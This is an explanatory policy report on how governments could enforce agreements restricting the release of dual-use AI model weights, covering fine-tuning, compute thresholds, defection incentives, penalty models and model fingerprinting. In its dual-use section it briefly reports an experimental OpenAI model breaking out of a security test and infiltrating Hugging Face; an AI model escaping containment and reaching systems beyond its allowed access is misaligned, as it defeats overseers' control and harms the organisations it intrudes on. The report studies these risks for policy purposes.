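# Enforcing International Agreements That Restrict the Release of Dual-Use AI

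## What an agreement on releasing AI models would restrict

An international agreement on the release of dual-use AI would commit governments to preventing developers under their jurisdiction from publishing AI models that could help someone do serious harm. No binding agreement of this kind exists at the end of 2026. The obvious precedents are arms control and export rules for sensitive technology, but an AI model is an unusual thing for either to cover because it is a file that anyone who has it can copy at almost no cost.

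### Weights, and what happens when a developer publishes them

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is essentially a very long list of numbers called *weights* (or parameters). During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's output, and the finished weights hold what the model has learned. Someone who obtains them can run, study and alter the model without repeating the training, which is the expensive part.

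Most leading American developers sell *hosted access*. The weights stay on the company's servers, and users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software query the model. The company can block requests, close accounts and fix safeguards that prove weak. In an *open-weight release*, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download, typically on Hugging Face, the main online repository for such models. People often call these models "open source", but the term usually overstates how open they are. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code.

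Publication matters to an agreement mainly because the developer cannot recall the copies and users can remove the safeguards. They can do this, for example, by *fine-tuning*, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Özcan and colleagues describe this as cheap and easy, and they cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by accident. Licence terms do not help much. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military users allegedly used them anyway.

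### Dual-use capabilities

A *dual-use capability* is an ability that can be used for defence or science and also to cause serious harm. The standard cyber example is finding software vulnerabilities, because defenders who want to repair flaws and intruders who want to use them to break in search in much the same way.

Both uses occurred in 2026. That summer, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and infiltrated Hugging Face. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions hindered its analysis of some of the malicious code, so it switched to a Chinese open-weight model. In October, researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against organisations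 in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

In biology, a model that could predict how a mutation changes a virus's resistance to antibodies would help vaccine designers, but it would also help someone trying to make a more dangerous virus. The evidence for this risk consists more of forecasts than of incidents. Özcan and colleagues describe a broad consensus that future models are highly likely to give significant help to motivated users of average expertise, in areas from creating pathogens to automating cyberattacks. They cite the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, to which expert delegations from 30 countries contributed.

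### Who publishes weights, and how far open models trail closed ones

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3 (Z.AI), Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 (Alibaba). In the United States, Meta has published the weights of several models, and OpenAI offers some open-weight models alongside its closed products. Mistral, in France, is the best-known European developer. Chinese models are also widely used. Hall cites a Mozilla count in which seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026.

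These models trail the best closed ones by months, though estimates of the lag vary by subject. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months in July 2026, according to Hedlin. In 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI published a broader estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, which Özcan and colleagues repeat. The two estimates measure different things, so they don't establish a trend. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, despite talk of China catching up.

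If the top closed laboratories keep a new hacking ability to themselves and nobody else changes course, the British estimate implies that an open model with similar ability will appear in about half a year. The developers whose participation matters most are therefore those a few months behind who would otherwise publish their models.

Some of those developers have recently become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the full version's weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models. These changes followed the Chinese government's October 2026 proposal for export controls on AI. The timing suggests that the proposal had an effect, though the companies may also have had commercial reasons.

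### Three different promises

"Restricting release" can refer to at least three commitments, and they call for quite different kinds of enforcement.

The narrowest is a *release commitment*, a promise not to publish the weights of any model above a set level of capability. It requires an agreed test of what a model can do, and the test has to account for what other people will do to the model after publication. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger comes from the "harness", the surrounding software that lets a model run code or act on files by itself. A model that looks harmless as a plain chatbot might therefore exceed that level once someone fine-tunes it and connects it to tools.

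A *training commitment* applies earlier and bars anyone from training a model above a *compute threshold* (a set amount of computation or hardware) without supervision. The size of a training run is usually measured in *FLOP*, each of which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. China's draft export rules use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the Beijing law firm JT&N. That threshold helps determine which technology is controlled and does not limit training.

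A threshold can also count hardware. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*: the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used data-centre chip, that would provide the same computing capacity. To get a sense of scale, take an H100 as performing roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and suppose that a developer achieves 40% of that in practice. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then needs

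10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days.

Finally, a *funding commitment* would forbid financing anyone who breaks the release or training rules. It would bind investors and public funders even if they never train or release a model themselves.

A release commitment is hard to enforce by itself because publication is quick and easy to hide until it has happened. At one byte per weight, a model with two trillion weights takes up about two terabytes and fits on a single consumer hard drive. A single employee or thief could upload it, and nobody could reverse the release by the time an inspector noticed. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists either, so a release commitment without any control on training relies on trusting everyone who already has a dangerous model not to release it.

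An inspector has much more to find with a large training run, which occupies tens of thousands of chips for months in buildings that draw a lot of electricity. The exception is a run that many independent parties carry out together over the internet, because no single site has to cross the threshold. Such a project may still need money before it can start, which is the main reason to add a funding commitment.

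An agreement with a training commitment still needs the capability line. Developers can use *distillation*, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, to recreate part of the older model's ability efficiently. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy director, accused Moonshot of improperly distilling American models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. If distillation works well enough, a model can be dangerous even if its training run stays below the threshold.

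### The dispute over openness

Supporters of open release start with its practical benefits. Open models are often cheaper, and companies can adapt them while keeping confidential data on their own machines. Direct evidence of the economic effect is thin, so Özcan and colleagues rely on a study of ordinary open-source software, which projects a long-run contribution of about 2.2% to national GDPs. Security researchers also value open models for work that closed ones block, as the Hugging Face case showed. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that he doubts American restrictions could keep capable models from malicious actors elsewhere, and that he objects to leaving the most powerful systems with a few companies. Hedlin adds the diplomatic argument that if the United States and China both published frontier open models, their commitments would be comparable, whereas an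 American proposal to limit a kind of model that only China makes would look like an attempt to cripple a competitor. Stoica's doubt about effectiveness concerns restriction by one country, so it would lose most of its force against an agreement that Chinese developers also kept. His worry about concentrated power would still apply to such an agreement and might grow.

The main argument for restricting the release of models is that it can't be undone. A company can correct a mistake in a hosted model within days, but a mistake in a published model lasts as long as copies of it do. Özcan and colleagues argue that, without systematic testing in advance, the world may learn that a model crossed a dangerous threshold only after people have misused it. They conceded in July 2025 that no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had yet occurred. Attacks that CrowdStrike has since described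 show that hackers do use these models, though the attacks were far from catastrophic. Some Chinese developers share the concern. Ding and Anderson quote Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who expects the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological ones, to reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm".

*Tiered release* falls between these two positions, with the degree of access depending on a risk assessment of each model. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish weights when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks, and restrict or withhold access when there are credible threats of misuse. Individual firms already do something like this. Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and lets selected organisations use it for defensive security work. Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about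 vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. But each firm chooses its own tests and thresholds, so one company can publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release. A tiered agreement would have to set common tests, and it would probably be harder to enforce than a flat ban because a developer accused of a breach could argue that its model belonged in a lower-risk tier.

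### What exists at the end of 2026

The United States has no general pre-release test that open-weight models must pass. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. On 4 August, White House officials told American AI companies that the programme would exclude open-weight models, including those of their Chinese rivals, The Straits Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter. The decision went against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had argued that open models help AI's long-term development and its security. The exemption means that the review does not cover the models that cannot be recalled once released. Including them may not have achieved much, however, because a Chinese developer could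 have declined to take part.

Talks between Washington and Beijing have produced a forum but no limits on release. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, China's commerce ministry confirmed (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit the same month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). This was the closest the announced agenda came to addressing open weights. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

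Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether the session took place or whether open weights came up.

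The most detailed official text on moving weights across a border is probably China's unilateral draft of export controls. It would ban the export of six AI technologies and restrict the export of 17 others. On JT&N's reading, the draft can cover a model's weights if the model took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, has at least two trillion parameters or meets a standard for world-leading capability. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they license the listed technologies, including model weights, for use abroad. The controls would not cover hosted access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

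The draft would grant open-sourcing an automatic licence and exempt technology already in the public domain, according to *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times. For most powerful models, the rule would therefore give Beijing notice of a release without stopping it. The automatic licence presumably would not cover banned items, which include AI for generating malicious code, because Chinese law provides export licences for restricted technology but not for prohibited technology. The controls were still a proposal in early December, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

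## Defection: who would break a promise not to release, and why

*Defection* means breaking, openly or in secret, a commitment that one has accepted. A government that never joined an agreement can't defect from it. Its *non-participation* is legal, although a model published from its territory does as much harm as one published in breach of a promise. *Withdrawal*, which means leaving under the agreement's own exit rules, is also legal. The other parties can treat defection as a wrong that justifies a penalty, but they would need some other ground for pressuring a country that stayed out or left.

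### Thefts, leaks and disobedient firms

If criminals break into a company's servers and post the weights of its AI model online, the company's government has not defected unless it had promised to make developers secure their weights and neglected to do so. If the thieves worked for the intelligence service of another party to the agreement, that party has defected.

A "leak" that a government tolerates is harder to classify. Suppose an employee posts the weights, the company expresses regret and the authorities do nothing. The government has secretly defected by allowing what it promised to prevent, but at first the leak looks like an ordinary theft. The authorities' later conduct is probably the best evidence. In mid-2026, Chinese officials discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, according to a person quoted in The Straits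 Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. If a government had such a law and prosecuted nobody after a major leak, other parties could reasonably become suspicious.

A firm may publish a model against the wishes of the government that signed the treaty. Whether the government has then defected depends on what it promised. If it guaranteed that no covered model would come out of its territory, any publication is a breach, whatever the government did to stop it. If it promised reasonable efforts, such as licensing, inspections and prosecutions, then the firm has broken domestic law, but the government has defected only if it didn't make those efforts.

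Governments would probably promise only reasonable efforts to prevent releases, since none of them can watch every engineer who could copy the weights. A government could then allow a release and blame it on a disobedient firm. China would find this excuse harder to use than most countries would. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) argues that Beijing can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. Webster infers that officials did not see the open releases up to August 2026 as an unacceptable risk.

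Even so, outsiders may struggle to tell whether a firm has defied its government or has its permission. In October 2026, four days after the Chinese government proposed its export controls, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that helps AI models run more efficiently. The draft controls restrict technology for speeding up leading models. Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that DeepInfer supports a DeepSeek model that was then the most used on OpenRouter, so it would arguably need a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) raises but does not answer the question of whether DeepSeek had the commerce ministry's approval beforehand. DeepInfer is not a model and the licensing rules were not yet in force, so nobody has established a breach. But if the same doubts surrounded the release of dangerous model weights, other governments could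 not tell whether the firm had defied its government, received approval or used a gap in the rules.

Developers can also undo much of an agreement without breaching it. ChinaTalk points out that China's draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final. A treaty would create the same incentive between its signature and its entry into force. Once the rules apply, developers can design models that fall outside them. Using figures from Epoch AI, ChinaTalk counts only four Chinese models above the draft's threshold of two trillion parameters, and warns that laboratories could keep later models just below it. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the draft's computing threshold.

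### What a firm gains by publishing

A developer a few months behind the frontier has trouble selling hosted access because customers can buy a better model elsewhere. By publishing its weights, it offers something that the leaders mostly don't. Webster adds that Chinese laboratories in particular have too few advanced chips to serve many users while training their next models, and that publishing the weights lets other companies run the models on their own hardware. An open release also attracts attention, which helps a start-up find investors and staff.

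The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from a free-market think tank in New York, attributes the popularity of Chinese models largely to price. Any cloud company can host a public model, and competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. In autumn 2026, DeepSeek charged $3.96 for a million output tokens (pieces of text, typically a little shorter than a word) from its V4 Pro model, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). The two models are not equally capable, so these list prices give only a rough idea of the saving on equivalent work. The Manhattan Institute also cites a Hugging Face report in which Chinese models made up 41% of the site's downloads in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American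 models.

The firm takes these gains, while most of the harm from misuse falls on other people. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, writes a laboratory's objective as

U = π − χJ,

where π is profit, J is the total harm that follows from its release policy, and χ is the share of that harm that the laboratory itself bears. If χ is close to zero, the laboratory publishes whenever publication pays, however much harm it does to others. The same formula can produce too much secrecy. A laboratory that sells access profits from exclusivity whether or not its secrecy protects anyone.

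The commercial motive for release may fade as a developer catches up. By April 2026, six months before the export proposal, Alibaba had kept its best model closed for the first time. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* treats this as a business decision, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai went on publishing their models. A firm gives up more revenue by publishing a model that is good enough to sell. Capable developers that are still behind are therefore probably the most tempted to defect, and which developers are in that position will change over the life of an agreement.

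### Beijing's mixed motives

Open models bring the Chinese government influence. Webster lists several benefits: developers around the world build on Chinese technology, some may buy Chinese cloud services, and cheap models undercut expensive American ones while Washington restricts China's chip supply. China also has a new institution for spreading its models, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026.

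Beijing has nevertheless sent mixed signals. At the World AI Conference that month, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness". Some observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights, but Webster thinks they read too much into one line. Xi next spoke of ensuring "security and controllability", and he closed by appealing for better safeguards against loss of control. The Straits Times reported that the commerce ministry had been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, including open ones. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the planning ministry also tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and the national standards body began drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models.

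A commerce ministry spokesperson justified China's October 2026 export proposal by the risk that non-state actors would use AI to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Yet the draft's automatic licences would let most open releases go ahead, although Colville notes that the ministry could later use the same licences to delay or block them. Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* similarly argues that Beijing is leaving these releases alone for now while making clear that it could stop them. In late November, the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described the range of activities that exporters had to register as still unsettled.

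Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely than fear of dissidents to turn Beijing against open weights. He doubts that dissidents would be the reason because the best models need expensive hardware and the state already monitors the platforms on which anyone could reach a large audience. Cyberattacks had evidently not been enough to change Beijing's position by August, but the October proposal emphasizes attacks against infrastructure, which suggests that this concern has grown since. If so, enforcement becomes easier, because a government that restricts releases to protect itself needs less outside pressure to keep its promise.

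### States without leading laboratories

Countries without a frontier laboratory want model weights partly because a foreign supplier can cut off hosted access. In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered that foreign nationals be denied access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone, The Straits Times reported. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable, but foreign governments had seen that they could lose access. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model in this way, although the developer can stop publishing new versions.

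Several countries already rely on Chinese weights. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Rakuten built its AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it launched in March, on DeepSeek V3 and received money from a government programme. Singapore's flagship Sea-Lion model uses Alibaba's Qwen. In India, Shivam (2026) warns in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Beijing's draft export controls could leave businesses unsure about future releases from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

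These countries are unlikely to publish a record-breaking model of their own soon. They matter to an agreement more because they would be asked to help punish a defector whose model they were using. A government whose hospitals and ministries had just installed the new weights would have a reason to look for excuses not to help.

### Principle, and the American case for more openness

Some developers publish because they think it is right. Colville describes an open-source community that prides itself on policing its own work through peer review and on releasing information without restrictions. Fines and lost contracts do little to deter someone who believes that publication prevents a few companies from controlling a powerful technology. Such an engineer might accept losing a job, or worse, in order to publish.

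Pressure for more release also comes from the United States. Hedlin wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, so that the world does not depend on Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving leading American laboratories the antitrust protection they want in order to cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

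Neither proposal requires anyone to release a dangerous model, and an agreement with a high capability threshold could allow both. But the Manhattan Institute also wants American releases to be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, and it concedes that the range of models that are good enough, safe enough and commercially tolerable may be narrow. If Chinese models approached the threshold, American developers would have to match them or stop competing. Either the United States or China could therefore defect.

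### Whom withholding delays

A government could also break its promise because it believed release would improve security. Commey's model helps show when that belief might be right. The model compares two groups that want a capability a laboratory is withholding. *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, may be able to steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a comparable model released abroad. *Distributed defenders*, such as small organisations and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, often have fewer options.

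Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that a group still has none after t years is then e^(−λt). Immediate release would give the capability to everyone, so on average it adds

u × e^(−λt)

to what the group can do at that date, where u measures how useful the model is to the group. If the model is equally useful to both groups, release adds more to defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. Adversaries who would have had the capability anyway gain little from its publication.

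In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The model is somewhat more useful to adversaries, with u at 1.10 against 0.95. With these values, the formula gives the following gains from release at a horizon of one year:

- defenders: 0.95 × e^(−0.70) ≈ 0.47
- sophisticated adversaries: 1.10 × e^(−0.95) ≈ 0.43

This difference is small and depends on the horizon. With the same values, adversaries gain more over any period shorter than about seven months, because few of them have found a substitute by then. The ordering also reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. Commey gives an example in which release is equally useful to both groups, and the rates of finding a substitute are 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders. After a year, release adds 0.82 to the adversaries and 0.22 to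 the defenders.

All of these parameters are illustrative rather than estimated from data, and Commey says explicitly that the result does not show release to be better. One reason is that a release gives nearly the whole capability to a third group, *opportunistic attackers*, who have almost no chance of finding a substitute. Another is that publication is irreversible.

When Commey adds up these harms and the benefits of access, giving selected defenders the model first and publishing it later comes out slightly ahead in his baseline. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of cases and permanent controlled access in 18.3%. But the share for controlled access varied from 7.7% to 32.3% when he narrowed or widened the input ranges, so these percentages mostly reflect his choice of ranges and aren't probabilities that a policy is right.

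The model describes a single laboratory's choice and takes as given the rates at which adversaries and defenders find substitutes. An international agreement would change those rates. Both groups find some substitutes in foreign releases, so an agreement that held would slow them down and a breach would speed them up. A breach would also weaken the other parties' reasons to comply. Once sophisticated adversaries can download an equivalent AI model, withholding no longer delays them, though it may still deny defenders something useful.

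### The size of the penalty

Whatever the motive, a government or firm that weighs costs against benefits will comply if

G < p × q × S.

Here G is the gain from defecting, p is the chance that others detect the breach and attribute it (establish to others' satisfaction who committed it), q is the chance that they then impose the penalty, and S is the size of the penalty in the same units as G. The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) made this way of reasoning about offenders standard in economics.

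Take an illustrative case in which G = 10, p = 0.9 and q = 0.3. The penalty has to satisfy

S > 10 ÷ (0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 37,

so it must be nearly four times the gain. Perfect detection would help surprisingly little, since raising p to 1 only lowers the requirement to about 33. If the other parties instead doubled the chance that they would act, from 0.3 to 0.6, a penalty of about 19 would be enough. Delay makes things worse. If the penalty arrives two years after the release and the government discounts the future at 10% a year, the original 37 becomes about 45.

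A low value of q is realistic here. Punishing a defector does not bring the weights back, and it usually hurts the punisher too, for example through lost trade, so each government would prefer that others do it. Governments may all agree beforehand that a breach deserves a severe response, then find after the release that their main reason to carry it out is to deter future breaches.

The condition describes *deterrence by punishment*, which means discouraging an act by threatening a penalty afterwards. Such a threat has little force against anyone who publishes on principle or expects to escape the penalty. For them, the parties would need *deterrence by denial*, which means making the act hard to carry out, for instance by limiting who can copy the weights or stopping the training run before there is anything to publish.

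### Why governments cannot answer in kind

Many international agreements rely on *reciprocity*, which means that if one party breaks a rule, the others stop following that rule toward it. The usual example is trade. When a member of the World Trade Organization illegally raises a tariff and refuses to lower it, the injured country can get permission to raise its own tariffs by an equivalent amount. The retaliation hurts the offender, and both sides can return to the old tariffs when the dispute ends.

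Retaliating in kind does not work for model weights. Suppose a Chinese developer published a model with dangerous hacking abilities and the United States responded by publishing an American one. Attackers everywhere, including those who target Americans, would have two such models instead of one. Chinese companies could also benefit from the American model. If Beijing later returned to compliance, Washington could not withdraw its release in exchange. The threat is also hard to believe, because most leading American laboratories keep their weights private for commercial reasons.

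The penalty therefore has to come from another field, such as restricted access to chips, foreign markets, finance or hosted AI services. The parties can limit such penalties to the offender and lift them later. But they need to agree on how large a penalty should be, and nobody can say how much lost trade equals one published model. Economic sanctions also have a mixed record of changing governments' behaviour.

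### One release is enough

A release does the same harm however many other developers keep their promises. This is a *weakest-link problem*, in which the least restrained actor determines the outcome for all. The economist Jack Hirshleifer, who introduced the idea in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), illustrated it with a low-lying island where each resident maintains a stretch of the sea wall, and whether the island floods depends on the lowest stretch.

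Imagine ten actors who could each publish a dangerous model, and suppose that each is 98% likely to comply in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody publishes for three years is

0.98^(10 × 3) = 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55.

The chance of at least one release is therefore 45%, even though each actor is very reliable. For a 90% chance of no release over the same period, each actor would need to have about a 99.65% chance of complying each year.

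Treating the actors as independent is a simplification, because a political crisis or a sudden fall in training costs would tempt many of them at once. Breaches would then cluster, making a period with none more likely. If all ten actors always acted alike, the chance of three years without a breach would be 0.98³, or about 94%. The true chance is presumably between that and the figure for independent actors. The calculation also keeps the number of capable actors at ten, but that number will probably grow as training becomes cheaper, which would make a breach more likely.

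A single release also does not give everyone the capability immediately. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for running Kimi K3, so people who can download a model may not be able to run it. This might give defenders some time after a breach, but it wouldn't slow a well-funded adversary much, and developers often follow a large model with smaller versions that need less hardware.

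### Do governments need the threat of punishment?

Scholars have argued since the 1990s about how much treaties depend on penalties. Abram Chayes, a legal scholar, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former American defence official, argued against relying on penalties in *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They thought that governments generally intend to keep the agreements they negotiate, and usually fall short because of ambiguous wording, a lack of administrative capacity, or the time it takes to change an economy. They recommended *management*, which consists of regular reporting, clarification of the rules, technical help and persuasion. They considered sanctions costly, hard to organise and rarely useful.

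George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was high and penalties were rare, but thought this might be because governments mostly sign agreements that require little of them. They defined the *depth* of an agreement as how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. A promise to cut tariffs slightly creates little temptation to cheat, so it needs little enforcement. Deeper cuts increase the gain from cheating, so the penalty has to increase too. In the condition above, a shallow agreement has a G close to zero, so almost any S is enough.

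The AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing is a very shallow agreement. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that it has no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. Even if both governments kept to it perfectly, that would not be evidence that they would keep a ban on releases.

Management would still solve some problems that a release agreement is likely to have. China's draft covers models that rank in the global top ten by measures such as performance, usage and training efficiency, and ChinaTalk observes that ranking organisations frequently disagree. If a treaty used a test like that, a developer could misjudge in good faith whether its model was covered. A country with a small regulator might also miss a release that it wanted to stop. Clearer rules and technical help are a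 better response to such cases than sanctions.

For deliberate releases, though, Downs and his colleagues have the stronger argument. A ban would deprive Chinese developers of a main route to customers and their government of a source of influence, so for China it would be a deep agreement. The Chayeses were also content with an "acceptable" overall level of compliance, which managers could improve over time. That is sensible for pollution or fishing, where a country that exceeds its limit this year can do better next year. With model weights, the acceptable level is close to perfect compliance, because a released model will be on thousands of hard drives before the managers can meet.

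The depth of a ban can change, however. A ban would require little change from the leading American laboratories today because they already keep their best weights to themselves. If Beijing came to see powerful open models as a threat to China's own infrastructure, it would want to restrict them anyway, and a modest penalty might be enough to deter any remaining temptation to release them. If it doesn't, the enforcement view implies that a ban would last only as long as the other parties could threaten a penalty several times larger than the gain from breaking it. Governments that cannot make such a threat might do better to start with a shallower promise, such as advance notice of releases and shared testing.

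## Detecting a breach and proving who committed it

Before the parties to a release agreement can punish a breach, they have to establish that someone published a model, that the model exceeded the agreed threshold, who published it, and whether the publisher's government permitted the release. Publication is easy to notice because the public has to be able to find a model to use it. The other points are much harder to prove, and the uncertainty compounds across them.

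In the condition G < p × q × S, p is the chance that others detect and attribute the breach. Suppose that they notice 99% of releases, can show in 80% of those cases that the model was above the line, can then identify the publisher 70% of the time, and can prove the government's permission in half of the cases that are left. These figures are only illustrative, but they give

p = 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.28.

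With a gain of 10 and a 30% chance that the others act, the penalty now has to be about 120, compared with 37 when p was 0.9. If the treaty made each government responsible for any covered release from its territory, nobody would have to prove that the government had permitted it. That would raise p to about 0.55, and a penalty of about 60 would be enough, but few governments would probably agree to this.

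### What a published file reveals

Some limits are easy to check once a model's weights are public. For example, anyone can count its parameters. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, so it exceeds the two-trillion threshold in China's draft export rules.

A limit on training computation is harder to apply because the file does not record how long the training lasted. Investigators can use a standard rule of thumb,

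FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it processed in training. They can read N from the published files, but they usually have to take the developer's word for D. A model with N = 200 billion and D = 20 trillion took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the developer really used 90 trillion tokens, the total was about 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is over China's line.

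Even a rough estimate of a model's training compute can reveal an undeclared training run. If a new model must have taken 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and no registered data centre reported a run of that size, somebody trained it outside the system. Published models have already prompted similar questions. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that a US House committee report concluded that DeepSeek had developed its model with Nvidia chips that American rules bar from export to China. This is an allegation by a politically interested committee, not a court's finding.

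A limit based on capability causes the most trouble, because two governments can test the same model file and disagree about what it can do if one of them fine-tuned it or gave it better tools. The treaty would need to specify how hard testers should try to draw out a model's capabilities.

### What fingerprinting can establish

Researchers can often work out which earlier model a published model is based on. The simplest evidence is in the files released with the model. Homeland Security News Wire reports that people inspected the configuration files of Rakuten's AI 3.0 and identified DeepSeek V3 as its basis.

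*Fingerprinting* uses the weights themselves. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, treat each layer of a model as a set of matrices (grids of numbers) and calculate the overall size of each matrix W as

t(W) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

where the σ's are its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Listing t(W) for every layer gives a profile of the model. The researchers then correlate the profiles of two models and average the result over seven types of matrix. A score near 1 means that the two profiles rise and fall together.

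In tests on more than 110 pairs of open-weight models, models that shared a base scored close to 1. The method also distinguished unrelated models from models of different sizes in the same series, which three older methods did poorly or could not do. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two generations from the same developer, averaged 0.479, between the typical scores for unrelated models and for models in the same series.

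Chen and colleagues tell apart models with the same base by comparing the directions of the matrices instead of their sizes. A model's score against the original falls as a developer trains it further. A Llama model scored 0.976 after they fine-tuned it on 10% of a small data set, and 0.889 after they used the whole set. Alibaba's own instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.632. Investigators may therefore be able to tell which model a file descends from and, very roughly, how much someone has changed it.

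It is less clear how well such fingerprints survive heavier changes. Chen and colleagues found that the family relationship remained visible after several common modifications, including merging with other models. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, rates fingerprints from weights as typically weak after distillation or merging unless the method is specifically designed to handle those changes. Chen and colleagues tested their own method, so their result needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it in a dispute between governments.

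In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), Yoon and colleagues accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B instead of training it from scratch. Huawei denied this. Chen and colleagues later tested Yoon's method, which compares how widely the weights vary in each layer. It gave high scores to models with a common base, but its scores for unrelated models and for models in the same series overlapped considerably. A high score is a good reason to investigate, but a treaty body would also want to know how often unrelated models score as high.

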